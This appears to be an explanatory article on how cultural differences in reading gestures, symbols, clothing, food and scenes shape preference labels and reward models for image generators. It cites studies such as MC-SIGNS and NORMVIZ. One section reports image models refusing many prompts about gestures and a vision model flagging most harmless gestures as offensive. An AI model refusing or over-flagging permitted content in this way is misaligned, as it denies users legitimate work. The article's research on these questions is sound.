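# Cultural variation in reading images and its effect on multimodal preference data

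## What is a preference label on an image, and where does culture enter it?

People who grew up with different conventions can agree on every object in a picture and still disagree about what it means or whether it is in good taste. Anthropologists and art historians have long studied such differences. These differences now matter to artificial intelligence as well, because developers use preference data to tune the models that make and describe images. Preference data records which output people chose, or how they rated outputs. The people who supply these judgments, called annotators, base them on a reading of the image, which is what they take it to show, to mean and to be worth. Annotators draw on their culture, meaning a group's shared conventions and expectations, to form that reading.

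### One choice, from annotator to model

Suppose someone types "a wedding guest" into a text-to-image model, which generates images from written prompts, and gets two pictures. In picture A, a man in a dark suit smiles at the camera and joins his thumb and forefinger in a circle. In picture B, much the same man holds a glass. Both fit the prompt. An annotator who takes the circle to mean "perfect" finds A livelier and picks it. In *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*, Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) use this gesture as an example of how meaning shifts between cultures. It signals approval in American culture but is deeply offensive in Turkey and Brazil, and an annotator who learned it in either country may well pick B.

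Pick-a-Pic is a public collection of more than 500,000 image preferences, according to *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026). Each example contains a prompt, two generated images, and a label marking the preferred image or a tie. The label does not record the annotator's reason, which may have been the gesture in image A, its light, or the six-fingered hand in image B.

Culture can also affect which images annotators are given to choose from. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (2024), a survey of language datasets, separates culture in the data from culture in the labels, and the distinction also applies to images. If the generator draws every wedding guest as a man in a dark suit, an annotator who would have preferred a guest in a sari has no such image to choose.

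A developer trains a reward model on many such records. The model takes an image and its prompt and returns a single number that predicts human preference. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists several uses for this number: filtering training images, fine-tuning a generator, picking the best of several finished images, and comparing one generator with another. To pick the best image, a developer generates n images, scores them all, and shows the one with the highest score. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning changes the generator itself so that its images score higher on average, with a penalty for drifting too far from what it produced before. If pictures like A tend to win, the tuned model will make more of them for users in both Istanbul and Chicago.

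Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested the effect of using a reward model's score to steer image generation. They paired pictures of people from particular demographic groups with prompts that didn't specify race, then adjusted the generator's starting noise to raise the score. With two widely used reward models, ImageReward and HPS, more than 80 percent of the images of Black subjects were classified as White after the adjustment. Raising a score meant to measure quality therefore also changed the subjects' apparent race. The test doesn't show that the annotators' taste caused this, since generators and prompt collections have biases of their own.

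Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, need a different kind of preference data. The image stays fixed and the annotator chooses between answers about it. For the question "What is the man in picture A signalling?", one annotator prefers "that everything is perfect" and another prefers "he is insulting someone". In practice, the two kinds of data mix. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), a method for training reward models on images and text together, turns existing choices between generated images into comparison questions for a vision-language model. The way someone read the pictures when comparing them can therefore shape a model that judges pictures in words.

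### The rule that turns choices into scores

Most reward models get from choices to scores by a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x) for the score of image x under a given prompt, and r(y) for the score of image y. Then

P(x chosen over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

The chance that a person picks x over y depends only on x's score minus y's. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible under this rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding 5 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

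The Bradley-Terry rule also assumes that each image has one hidden value under a given prompt, and that every choice is a noisy observation of that value. The formula has no term for the annotator. Suppose a hundred annotators compare A and B, and seventy choose A. The rule fits these counts by scoring A higher than B by ln(70/30), or about 0.85, which describes a population where each person picks A 70% of the time. But the same counts would come from seventy people who always choose A and thirty who always choose B because the gesture in A insults them. With one choice from each person, the two populations can't be distinguished from the counts, so they get the same scores. A system that shows only the top-scoring image will then show A every time, even if thirty of the hundred annotators find it insulting.

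The rule recovers the annotators' view well when they share one and sometimes make mistakes. The algebra would also allow a separate r for each group, but the standard version doesn't include this.

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how well the scores of widely used reward models predict human choices on a test set of preferences. The best model, HPSv3, was 66.8 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of the errors probably come from disagreement among the annotators, though an accuracy figure can't show how many.

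### Three steps in reading a picture

A viewer who rejects picture A for its gesture has done three things. First, the viewer recognised a man in a suit touching his thumb to his forefinger. Second, the viewer applied a convention that gives the gesture its meaning, which is "perfect" in one place and an insult in another. Third, the viewer evaluated the picture, which people might find charming, vulgar or wrong for a wedding. People who know the same convention can evaluate the picture differently. Two Brazilians may both know that the gesture is an insult, yet one of them finds the picture funny. An American who has read about Brazil may also know the convention and not be offended.

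The first two steps have a long history in the study of art. In *Meaning in the Visual Arts*, the art historian Panofsky explained them with the example of an acquaintance who lifts his hat. We need only practical experience of people and objects to see that the man is lifting his hat. Panofsky called this the primary or natural meaning, and he included the man's visible mood in it because we sense mood by everyday empathy. Recognizing the same gesture as a greeting is the secondary or conventional meaning. It requires knowledge of a custom peculiar to the Western world, which an ancient Greek would not have had and which Panofsky traced to armed men who removed their helmets as a sign of peace.

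His third level is the "intrinsic meaning", what the gesture reveals about the man's period, nation, class and personality. A scholar reaches it by comparing many observations, and it has little to do with liking or disliking. The third step in a preference label, evaluation, therefore doesn't come from Panofsky, and his three levels don't match the label's steps one to one.

Panofsky also doubted that recognition is free of convention. In a painting by Rogier van der Weyden, a child floats in mid-air, and we rightly take him for an apparition. In a miniature from around the year 1000, a city floats in empty space, but it is an ordinary city, because painters of that time used empty space as an abstract background. A viewer has to know the style to recognize correctly what is depicted. Image generators imitate many styles, so viewers can misread their output in the same way.

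In *Rhetoric of the Image*, an essay in *Image-Music-Text*, the French critic Roland Barthes (1977) drew a similar distinction using an advertisement for Panzani pasta, which shows packets, a tin, tomatoes, onions and peppers spilling from a string bag. The literal, or denoted, message is the objects themselves. The connoted message is what the viewer's culture adds, here including "Italianicity". Barthes observed that this second message depends on a specifically French familiarity with tourist stereotypes, and that an Italian would hardly notice it. So the people a picture seems to be about may be the least likely to notice what it connotes. Barthes added that viewers take in both messages at once and that analysts separate them only afterwards. He argued that all images have several possible meanings and that a caption fixes one of them. The prompt "a wedding guest" is a weak caption in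 this sense because it fixes who the man is but not what his hand gesture means.

Barthes's connotations include values (the half-open bag means freshness, and freshness is good). Research on preference data has to separate meaning from value, since an annotator may share one and not the other. In *The Last Dilution of the Panzani Soup*, the semiotician Sonesson (2023) calls the popular parallel between Barthes and Panofsky illusory, so the three steps here borrow from both men without being the theory of either. He also objects that Barthes relied on his own intuition, backed only by his membership in French culture. This is a weak method for scholars, but it fairly describes how an annotator works.

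One click merges all three steps, and this does measurable harm. Su and colleagues point out that the two images in an ordinary pair often differ in style, defects and correctness at once, so a model can score well on appearance alone. They compared HPSv3 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vision-language model it was built on. Preference training raised accuracy at predicting human choices from 56.6 to 66.8 percent. But accuracy fell from 83.4 to 66.9 percent on Winoground, which tests matching images to captions that describe the same things in different arrangements.

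### What stands in for culture

Yadav and colleagues describe culture broadly as the learned behaviours and symbolic systems that shape how people live together. No dataset records this directly. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 90 papers on culture in language models for *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* and found none that explicitly defined culture. The papers used stand-ins, most often region (37 of 90), language (35) or both (17). The survey excluded models that handle images, but image research takes much the same approach.

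Researchers group annotators by country or first language mostly for practical reasons. Annotators can state either in seconds, and researchers can then recruit equal numbers from each group. *Whose View of Safety* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), which collected judgments of harm in generated images, groups people by demographics "as a stand-in for lived experiences". The researchers chose their groups partly by what the recruiting platform offered, and used five ethnic categories: White, Black, Latinx, South Asian and East Asian.

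Each stand-in misses something different:

- Country hides regions, religions, classes and generations. One team that Adilazuarda and colleagues cite restricted itself to the Jakarta area because it thought a general culture hard to define even within Indonesia.
- Language crosses borders. Annotators in Lisbon and São Paulo may share Portuguese and have learned different gestures. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) warns against taking wider language coverage for cultural grounding.
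- Ethnicity covers a great many lives with one word. A South Asian annotator may live in Karachi or in Leeds.

Good evidence on ethnicity comes from outside AI. The economists Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017), in *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity*, used survey data from 76 countries and found that ethnic identity predicts people's norms, values and attitudes, but that these vary more within ethnic groups than between them. For preference data, this means that a person's ethnic group gives some information about how they will judge but is a poor guide to any one person. The surveys concern values, though, and differences in how people read hand gestures may not divide within and between groups in the same proportions.

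*Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) raises a deeper objection by treating culture as something people enact rather than a fixed thing they have. The same man may take the circle gesture as a joke from a friend and as an insult from a stranger, and recording his country won't capture that difference. This view seems right, but it is hard to build a dataset on. A modest solution is to claim only what researchers recorded, such as "annotators in Turkey chose B more often." Concluding from this finding that Turkish culture rejects A would be a guess.

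### Measuring agreement

To ask whether a disagreement is cultural, one first needs to know how much disagreement there is. Raw percentages mislead here, because two people who answer "fine" to nearly everything will often agree by luck. The usual remedy is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, mark ten items 0 or 1. If the items were pictures, 1 could mean "rude" and 0 "fine". Meg and Owen agree on six of the ten, so they differ 40 percent of the time. Fourteen of their twenty marks are 0, so two marks drawn at random from the twenty would differ about 44 percent of the time (2 × 14 × 6, divided by 20 × 19). Alpha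 is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095, which is barely better than chance.

Rastogi and colleagues report an overall inter-rater reliability of 0.24 for their harm judgments, which is low partly because they deliberately favoured images on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

A low alpha doesn't show who disagrees with whom. If a third annotator marked every picture exactly as Meg does, and a fourth exactly as Owen does, alpha for the four would be 0.38, even though agreement within each pair would be perfect. Four annotators making unrelated mistakes could also produce an alpha of 0.38. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to know which group each annotator belongs to and compare agreement within groups with agreement across them.

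## Which gestures, symbols, clothes, foods and scenes are read differently?

To compare agreement within and across groups, researchers need pictures that the groups might read differently. Hand gestures are the best documented, because since the 1970s researchers have shown the same gestures to people in many places and counted their answers. Researchers have fewer such counts for symbols, clothes, food and social scenes, where more of the evidence comes from custom and law.

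### Gestures

Emblems are the gestures that matter most in still pictures. An emblem has a set meaning that a community shares. Examples are a wave for goodbye and a finger to the lips for silence. People can understand an emblem without hearing speech, so a photograph can convey its meaning.

The zoologist Desmond Morris and three colleagues published the best-known survey of emblems in 1979. They took 20 gestures to 40 places in Europe and around the Mediterranean, asked people what each one meant, and mapped the answers. The sample was 30 adult men in each place, or 1,200 in all, according to *HAVE HAND GESTURES BECOME GLOBALIZED?* (Kukić, 2018), a master's thesis that builds on the survey. Some gestures, such as the raised thumb and the thumb to the nose, were known across a very wide area. Others were known mainly in Italy, including the "cheek screw", a fingertip turned against the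 cheek. The survey left out women and covered some cultures much better than others.

Morris described several regional differences in how people read gestures in his book *Manwatching*, in a passage reprinted on *REGIONAL SIGNALS*, a UEFAP page for students of English. For example, most people in England take a tap on the side of the nose to mean "keep this secret", while in central Italy it is mainly a warning that someone else is crafty. A few people in each place give the other meaning, and Morris found gradual shifts like this more often than complete switches.

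The chin flick, in which the backs of the fingers sweep forward from under the chin, has different meanings in northern and southern Italy. In the north, as in France, it means "get lost". In the south it means "no" or "there is nothing", and isn't insulting. The change falls between Rome and Naples, so a dataset that records only "Italy" would mix the two readings and make a regional difference look like random disagreement. Morris noticed that the ancient Greeks colonised southern Italy up to about that line and that Greeks today use the southern meaning. Greek colonisation may explain the difference, though the geographical match doesn't prove it.

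*The Semiotics of French Gestures* (Calbris, 1990) describes an experiment in which French, Hungarian and Japanese viewers watched filmed French gestures and facial expressions. French viewers identified 85 percent correctly, Hungarians 46 percent and Japanese viewers 29 percent. The foreign groups were students in Budapest and Tokyo, and the experiment used only 34 expressions, so the order of the three groups is more reliable than the exact percentages. The foreign viewers interpreted a gesture by matching it to a familiar one or by looking for something it physically resembled.

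Some gestures are easier for outsiders to understand than others. In *A norming study of high-quality video clips*, Italian and American raters agreed on gestures that imitate bodily actions, such as sleeping or yawning. But every Italian rater recognised the cheek screw, which means "tasty" in Italy, while the Americans judged it meaningless. Even an unfamiliar emblem usually looks deliberate, however. Kirby and Jara-Ettinger examined more than 250 emblems from around the world and found that over 95 percent have forms that help an observer see that the person is trying to communicate. An annotator who doesn't know a gesture is therefore likely to notice it and guess its meaning, and the dataset won't distinguish that guess from other labels.

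For a study published in 2013, the psychologists David Matsumoto and Hyi Sung Hwang gave people in several world regions a list of verbal messages and asked which gestures expressed them. They then showed the gestures to other people from the same region to see which ones they recognised, according to *Cultural Gestures and Verbal Cues* by Humintell, Matsumoto's own company. Humintell's summary of the results, *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Emblematic Gestures* (2013), groups the differences by kind. All regions had insults but expressed them with different gestures. The ring of thumb and forefinger had several meanings, including "A-OK" and "money". Some messages had a gesture in only one region: an apology in South Asia, hunger in East Asia, and "the day after tomorrow" in the Middle East. This is only weak evidence that other regions lack such gestures, since participants may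 not have thought of them.

People in the same country can also read a gesture differently. *Incongruent gestures slow the processing of facial expressions* chose a picture of a fist as a hostile gesture, but some university students took it as encouragement for a friend. The average rating was neutral, though perhaps few of the students read it that way. Age can matter too. *The Multilingual CID-5* notes that the "horns", a fist with the first and little fingers extended, wards off the evil eye in traditional Mediterranean cultures and expresses a passion for heavy metal in modern England and the United States. Both meanings can exist in one family. According to Kukić, the singer Ronnie James Dio, who made the sign famous in heavy metal, learned it from his superstitious Italian grandmother.

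In most of these cases viewers recognise the same gesture but interpret it by different conventions. A still picture can also make the gesture itself harder to recognise. In Britain a V-sign means victory with the palm facing out and "up yours" with the palm facing in, and an image generator may draw the hand the wrong way round. A still of the cheek screw shows only a finger resting on a cheek, without the turning movement.

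Annotators should answer an open question, "What is this person telling the viewer?", before any question about rudeness. If they answer only "Is this gesture rude?", someone who knows the gesture is an insult but doesn't mind it gives the same "no" as someone who has never seen it.

### Which gestures offend, and where

*Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) introduces MC-SIGNS, a dataset that tests whether AI models know where a gesture is offensive. It covers 288 of the 2,125 possible pairings of 25 gestures with 85 countries. The team took 181 pairs from travel advice, etiquette guides and anthropological studies that describe a gesture as offensive somewhere, and added 43 to cover the United States and Canada. Language models suggested the remaining 64 when asked for countries where a gesture that offends Americans might be acceptable. The models were often wrong,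 but their suggestions added places that the guides had missed.

The team recruited 268 annotators from 51 countries. Each annotator saw a gesture's name, a description, two pictures and the name of a country, and rated the gesture "hateful", "offensive", "rude", "not offensive" or "unsure". They also explained what the gesture meant and described situations where people should avoid it. Five people judged each gesture-country pair. After the team removed spam, 1,408 labels remained, an average of 4.89 per pair.

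Two features of the design limit what we can infer from a label. First, the team matched annotators by United Nations subregion instead of by country, so a Brazilian could judge a gesture for Argentina. Second, the team asked annotators whether a gesture could offend other people, and told them to consider grandparents, minorities and past uses. A label of "rude" is thus a belief about what might upset somebody. The same annotator might happily choose a picture containing the gesture, so MC-SIGNS is better evidence of known conventions than of preferences.

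Yerukola and colleagues count a pair as offensive if at least three annotators call it hateful, offensive or rude, or if even one calls it hateful. Four of the five annotators for the OK sign in the United States called it not offensive, and one called it hateful because some white supremacists have used it as a code. The MC-SIGNS rule therefore labels the gesture offensive, though a majority vote would not. The table applies three possible rules to five of the pairs, with "offensive" covering all three negative labels.

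| Gesture and country | Labels from five annotators | Three offensive or one hateful (MC-SIGNS) | Three offensive | Five offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK sign, United States | 1 hateful, 4 not offensive | Offensive | Not offensive | Not offensive |
| OK sign, Turkey | 5 hateful | Offensive | Offensive | Offensive |
| OK sign, Argentina | 5 not offensive | Not offensive | Not offensive | Not offensive |
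| Showing the soles of the feet, Egypt | 4 rude, 1 not offensive | Offensive | Offensive | Not offensive |
| Showing the soles of the feet, United States | 5 rude | Offensive | Offensive | Offensive |

A rule that counts a gesture as offensive if any one annotator objects is sensitive to small minorities, but it is unreliable with only five annotators. Suppose one person in ten in a region considers a gesture hateful and the rest find it harmless. The chance that a random panel of five includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, so two such panels would reach different verdicts almost half the time. If the rule required three votes out of five, the gesture would count as offensive less than 1 percent of the time. A larger panel would help, since one with twenty annotators would include an objector 88 percent of the time. But a single careless click could also mark the gesture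 as offensive, and such a click becomes more likely as the panel grows.

The number of pairs counted as hateful in MC-SIGNS depends heavily on how many votes are required. At least one annotator chose "hateful" for 57 of the 288 pairs, but three or more chose it for only about four. Annotators also often disagreed about milder offence. At least one gave a negative label to 221 pairs, and at least one called 165 pairs not offensive, so the two sets must share at least 98 pairs. This means that in at least a third of the pairs, annotators from the same subregion disagreed about whether the gesture could offend at all. Krippendorff's alpha for the dataset is 0.39.

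The models tested in early 2025 handled offensive gestures poorly. When a prompt named an offensive gesture and the country, Google's Imagen 3 refused 47.7 percent of the time and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 refused 10.7 percent. Other prompts described a gesture only by its American purpose, such as wishing someone luck in Vietnam, where crossed fingers can offend women. DALL-E 3 drew the American gesture in 84.1 percent of these cases and Imagen 3 in 60.5 percent. GPT-4o, a model that describes images, flagged 87 percent of the offensive gestures but cleared only 42 percent of the harmless ones.

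All these models are now old. *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026), a newer test by some of the same researchers, covers social behaviour more broadly. It contains 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries. The two images in a pair differ only in a detail that matters locally, and a model must classify each one as following a local norm, breaking one, or doing neither. Guessing would get both images right in about 11 percent of pairs, and the best of the 21 models in the main test, Gemini 3.0 Flash, did so in 25.3 percent. When the team replaced the images with written descriptions, GPT 5.2 improved from 22.7 to 45.3 percent. They conclude that reasoning about norms is the harder problem, although a written description also directs the model to the detail that matters.

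Both models have since had successors, which may do better. Whatever the model, the test is limited because it keeps only pairs on which a majority of three annotators agreed. Fewer than 40% of the 8,456 candidate pairs passed this and the other quality checks. High accuracy on the remaining pairs would show that a model knows the conventions most annotators accept, but it would be weak evidence of how the model handles pictures that people in the same country read differently.

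### Popular lists of offensive gestures

Travel guides and training courses often list gestures to avoid abroad. FEMA's *Cross-Cultural Meanings of Nonverbal Cues*, a training page from the US emergency management agency, warns about the thumbs-up, the OK sign, pointing, finger snapping and glancing at one's watch. It doesn't name any country where these gestures offend or give the number of people there who would object.

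Guides that do name a place often name too large an area. In a book review for *The Spectator*, the linguist David Crystal repeats the common warning that the OK sign is obscene in South America. But all five MC-SIGNS annotators called it inoffensive in Argentina, and one summary of their answers describes it as a sign of agreement at the office. Five people from the subregion are too few to represent Argentina, but their answers cast doubt on a claim about the whole continent. The warning may still be accurate for Brazil.

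In MC-SIGNS, four of five annotators called showing the soles of the feet rude in Egypt, and all five called it rude in the United States, although the broad instructions probably raised both counts. Guides for Western travellers commonly present the gesture as an insult peculiar to the Arab world and parts of Asia. Reporting only the Egyptian answers would suggest a cultural difference that the American answers don't support.

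This bias arises because, as Yerukola and colleagues point out, guides record where a gesture is unacceptable and seldom mention where it is fine. MC-SIGNS took most of its pairs from such sources, so the share of offensive pairs in the dataset doesn't measure how often gestures offend in practice.

Old lists may also be out of date. Kukić tested this by showing 15 emblems to 70 people, many of them tourists, in Sarajevo in the summer of 2017. She expected American films and television to have spread American meanings. Australians did tend to give the American answers, but Turkish respondents more often gave the OK sign its local meaning. This is weak evidence, though, because 63 of the 70 were North Americans, Australians, New Zealanders or Europeans from the EU and Norway, so at most seven were Turkish. A dataset builder who wants to know whether a gesture still offends in Turkey would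 have to ask many more people of different ages and from different regions.

### Symbols

The swastika has two well-established meanings, and each is obvious to the people who grew up with it. Hindu families paint it on doorsteps and print it on wedding invitations to bring good fortune. Japanese maps mark Buddhist temples with it. For most Europeans, and for Jews in many countries, it stands for the Nazi party and the murder of Europe's Jews. Displaying the Nazi emblem in public is a crime in Germany, except for purposes such as art and teaching.

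Viewers can differ at all three steps of reading a swastika. The Nazi emblem usually stands on one corner, black on a white disc in a red field, while a Hindu swastika usually lies flat and often has four dots between its arms. A viewer who doesn't know these differences may recognise only "a swastika", and an image generator that tilts a Hindu swastika can make it resemble the Nazi emblem. Viewers also use the surroundings, such as a wedding invitation, to decide which convention applies, and cropping can remove that evidence. Even viewers who agree on the meaning may evaluate the picture differently. A Jewish annotator may understand that a family in Gujarat uses the symbol only to mean good luck and still not want to see the picture. For her answer to be useful, the form has to include "What does this symbol stand for here?" and "Would you mind seeing this picture?" as separate questions.

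People outside a political dispute may not recognize its signs. In the quenelle, a French gesture, one arm points stiffly downward while the other hand touches the shoulder or upper arm. Four of the five MC-SIGNS annotators called it hateful in France, where people compare it to a Nazi salute, and the fifth called it offensive. For South Korea, all five found it inoffensive and without meaning. A Korean annotator who prefers a picture of a man in this pose is therefore not making a judgment about antisemitism.

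The meaning of a colour can also vary from place to place. In Northern Ireland an orange sash identifies a member of the Orange Order, a Protestant organisation, and Catholic and Protestant neighbours may feel very differently about a picture of one. In the Netherlands orange is the colour of the royal family and the national football team. Asking annotators "Does anything in this picture show which side someone is on?" would reveal whether they had noticed a political meaning. The date of their answers also matters because meanings change. The OK sign, for example, acquired its white supremacist meaning in the United States only in the late 2010s.

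The number of objects in an image can affect its meaning. In the NORMVIZ study, Yerukola and colleagues describe a guest in Japan who brings a ceramic plate decorated with four koi fish. The Japanese word for four can sound like the word for death, so the plate makes an offensive gift, while a plate with three fish carries no special meaning. Any viewer can count the fish, but only some will think the number matters. An annotator elsewhere might prefer the plate with four fish because they fill the space better.

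### Clothing

A headscarf is easy to recognize in a picture, but its meaning depends on where the woman wearing it is and who is looking. Opinions of it differ so much that countries have made opposing laws. France banned headscarves and other conspicuous religious signs from state schools in 2004. Iran made head covering compulsory for women after the 1979 revolution. Turkey kept headscarves out of its universities for decades and later allowed them. Citizens of each country have argued on both sides, so nobody can infer an annotator's view from their nationality.

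The same headscarf may be a sign of faith to one viewer, a sign of state pressure to another, and to a third just what her grandmother wore to keep off the dust. Two Iranian annotators could both reject a generated picture of "a woman in Tehran", one because the scarf shows too much hair and the other because the prompt didn't mention a scarf at all. A reward model trained on their rejections would learn that the picture is bad but not how to improve it. To find out each annotator's reason, a developer could ask "Why do you think she is wearing this?" and then "What, if anything, would you change about her clothes?"

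Whether clothing seems modest depends on the setting as well as the country. An annotator who accepts bare shoulders in a picture of a beach may object to them in a picture of a church. Some Catholic churches in Italy turn away visitors in sleeveless tops, so standards can differ between two places in the same town, and an older parishioner and a teenage tourist may disagree about what is acceptable in either. An annotator can't apply the church's rule if the image shows the visitor but not the church.

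Two annotators can reject the same image of white clothing for different reasons. Suppose a text-to-image model draws "a wedding guest" as a woman in a plain white dress. An American annotator may reject the picture because guests traditionally leave white to the bride, and an Indian annotator may reject it because many Hindu widows and mourners wear plain white. Their labels would match, but they would accept different corrections. A black dress would be acceptable at a modern American wedding but might still look like mourning to guests at a traditional Chinese one.

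Brides customarily wear red in much of China and India, and have usually worn white in Europe and the United States since the nineteenth century. Generations differ within China, where many brides now wear a white gown for part of the day and red for another. An older relative and a recent bride might therefore disagree about which of two generated pictures looks more like a Chinese wedding. Asking annotators "Whose wedding is this, and what is each person's part in it?" would show whether they had taken the woman in white for the bride, a rude guest or a widow.

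### Food

Viewers sometimes don't recognise a food at all, which rarely happens with clothes. Natto, a Japanese dish of fermented soybeans, forms pale sticky threads when lifted with chopsticks. A viewer who has never seen it may take the threads for mould and mark the picture as showing spoiled food or a generator defect. Asking viewers "What dish is this?", with "I don't know" as an option, would separate dishes they don't recognise from dishes they dislike.

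People can disagree about what looks fresh even when they all recognise the food. In Hong Kong, diners in seafood restaurants often choose a live fish from a tank and expect it to arrive whole, with the head on. A shopper in Chicago who buys fish as fillets may find the eye unpleasant. If both were asked to choose the picture of "the fresher-looking meal", the diner could pick the whole fish and the shopper the fillets, even though they agree on what each picture shows. If the form also asked why, the diner might mention the clear eye and the shopper the clean white flesh.

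Whether a meal looks festive or cheap also depends on habit. Fast-food fried chicken is an everyday meal in the United States. In Japan, it became a popular Christmas dinner, which families order in advance, after an advertising campaign in the 1970s. An American annotator might see a bucket of chicken beside a decorated tree as sad or as a joke, while a Japanese annotator might see an ordinary family Christmas. Asking annotators when people would eat the meal reveals this difference more directly than asking them to rate how appealing the picture looks.

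Disgust is harder to change with an explanation. Kukić, drawing on earlier work on culture, notes that the same dish can delight one person and make another vomit because of the ideas each has learned about it. Many Hindus won't eat beef, and observant Muslims and Jews don't eat pork. Views also differ within India, where many people in Kerala eat beef, including many Christians and Muslims, while many other states restrict cattle slaughter. A picture of a beef curry labelled "traditional Indian food" could please an annotator in Kochi and offend one in Jaipur. "Would you eat this?" and "Would it be wrong to serve this to guests?" are different questions, though a vegetarian may answer no to both.

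The way people arrange food can matter as much as the food. One of the norms in NORMVIZ is that diners should not anchor chopsticks in their food. In Japan and China, chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice remind people of offerings to the dead. Someone who doesn't know this may find them an attractive finishing touch, and an image generator trained on such preferences could produce them repeatedly. An annotator would need to know the custom to notice the fault, and asking whether the food looks delicious wouldn't reveal it.

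### Scenes

Viewers of a social scene have to work out how the people in it relate to one another. Indians expect visitors to greet the eldest or most senior person first, and some people touch an elder's feet to show respect. *CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) turns this custom into the prompt "Grandchildren touching grandfather's feet at an Indian temple". A viewer who knows the custom sees affection and good manners, but someone else may see a child tying a shoelace or think the old man is humiliating the family.

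Order of greeting is even less visible. In a picture of a guest warmly shaking a young man's hand while his grandmother waits beside him, an outsider may see only a friendly welcome. An annotator who expects the guest to greet the grandmother first may find it rude, although no object is out of place. Asking annotators "Who is the most important person here, and is everyone treating them properly?" would reveal this difference, but asking whether the picture matches its prompt probably wouldn't.

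Pictures can't show every convention. NORMVIZ excludes a norm about a bride's family giving a Japanese tea set because a viewer can't tell which family the gift came from. It also leaves out norms such as "remain humble". Any image dataset will therefore cover visible customs better than those that depend on relationships or words, and a group whose manners are mostly verbal may appear to have fewer manners.

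People read religious scenes differently by generation as well as by country. According to *Cultural Atlas*, the guide from which Nayak and colleagues took their customs, most Iranians are Muslim, but many younger citizens have withdrawn from religion because of its politicisation, and devout people often practise privately at home. This description led to the prompt "Iranian family praying together at home". A devout Iranian might find the resulting picture ordinary, while a younger Iranian might recognise the prayer just as easily but think the picture shows her grandparents' country rather than her own. A developer would learn more by asking "Does this look like a family you know?" than by asking whether the scene is authentic.

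Cultural differences are hardest to find when they concern something missing from an image. Nayak and colleagues give the prompt "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding". The prompt doesn't mention a sacred fire or a priest, but people who know such weddings expect to see both. An outsider has no reason to miss them and may prefer a picture without them because it looks tidier. A preference label wouldn't show that one annotator noticed the omission and the other couldn't have.

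A developer can ask people who have attended such weddings whether anything they would expect to see is missing, but they won't all give the same answer. In the southern state of Tamil Nadu, the law has recognised "self-respect" marriages, which need neither a priest nor a fire, since 1967. An annotator in Chennai who grew up with these weddings might find the picture complete, while one in Varanasi might think the ceremony hadn't started.

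## Do people from different cultures see different things, or judge the same things differently?

A developer who finds that two groups prefer different pictures needs to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. An annotator who likes a picture of a plate with four koi fish may not know that the number four is associated with death in Japan, and a short note explaining this might change her mind. A note would probably not change the mind of a Jewish annotator who already knows what a Hindu swastika means to a family in Gujarat but would still rather not see it. Another annotator might have overlooked the swastika because it was small and near the edge, in which case the developer would only need to point it out.

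### What viewers notice

The psychologists Takahiko Masuda and Richard Nisbett published the best-known experiment on culture and attention in 2001. They showed American and Japanese students short animations of underwater scenes and asked what they had seen. According to their *Culture and Change Blindness* (2006), Americans tended to begin with the largest, brightest or fastest fish, while Japanese students were much more likely to begin with the surroundings, such as the green water or the rocks on the bottom. The Japanese students also reported over 60 percent more details about the surroundings.

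The students then looked at individual objects and said whether each had appeared in the animations. Japanese students were less accurate when a familiar object had a new background, but the background didn't affect the Americans' accuracy. Habits of speech can't easily explain this result, since the students only had to recognise an object.

Nisbett and Masuda (2007), in *Culture and Point of View*, attribute the difference to social life. They argue that East Asians grow up in dense networks of obligation and learn to watch relationships and surroundings, while Westerners are freer to concentrate on single objects. For example, an American mother playing with a toy truck might point out its nice wheels, while a Japanese mother might tell the child that the wall says "ouch" when the truck hits it. Several of their studies also included Asian Americans, whose answers always fell between those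 of the other two groups and were usually closer to those of European Americans. This pattern is more consistent with an effect of upbringing than of ancestry. Nisbett and Masuda also trace the contrast back to ancient Greek and Chinese thought, a claim that is much harder to test.

In 2006, Masuda and Nisbett measured attention by asking people to spot changes in images. In one experiment, a picture and an altered copy alternated on a screen, each for about half a second with a brief blank between them, until the viewer found the difference. The change was to either a main object, such as the colour of a vehicle, or the surroundings, such as the position of the clouds. The participants were 30 American and 36 East Asian students at the University of Michigan. The Americans found changes to main objects faster than changes to the surroundings. The East Asian students found both equally fast,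 and they found changes to the surroundings faster than the Americans did. The evidence for this pattern was statistically borderline (p = 0.05).

Two further experiments used animations to compare students in Michigan and Kyoto. The larger, with 60 students, found a clearer difference. But the researchers counted changes in an object's position or movement as changes to the context, so these results aren't only about backgrounds.

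Masuda and Nisbett also asked the students in the flicker experiment which objects were central to each picture. On average, 84 percent of the Americans and 83 percent of the East Asians named the objects the researchers had intended. The two groups agreed on what each picture was mainly of, even though they searched it differently.

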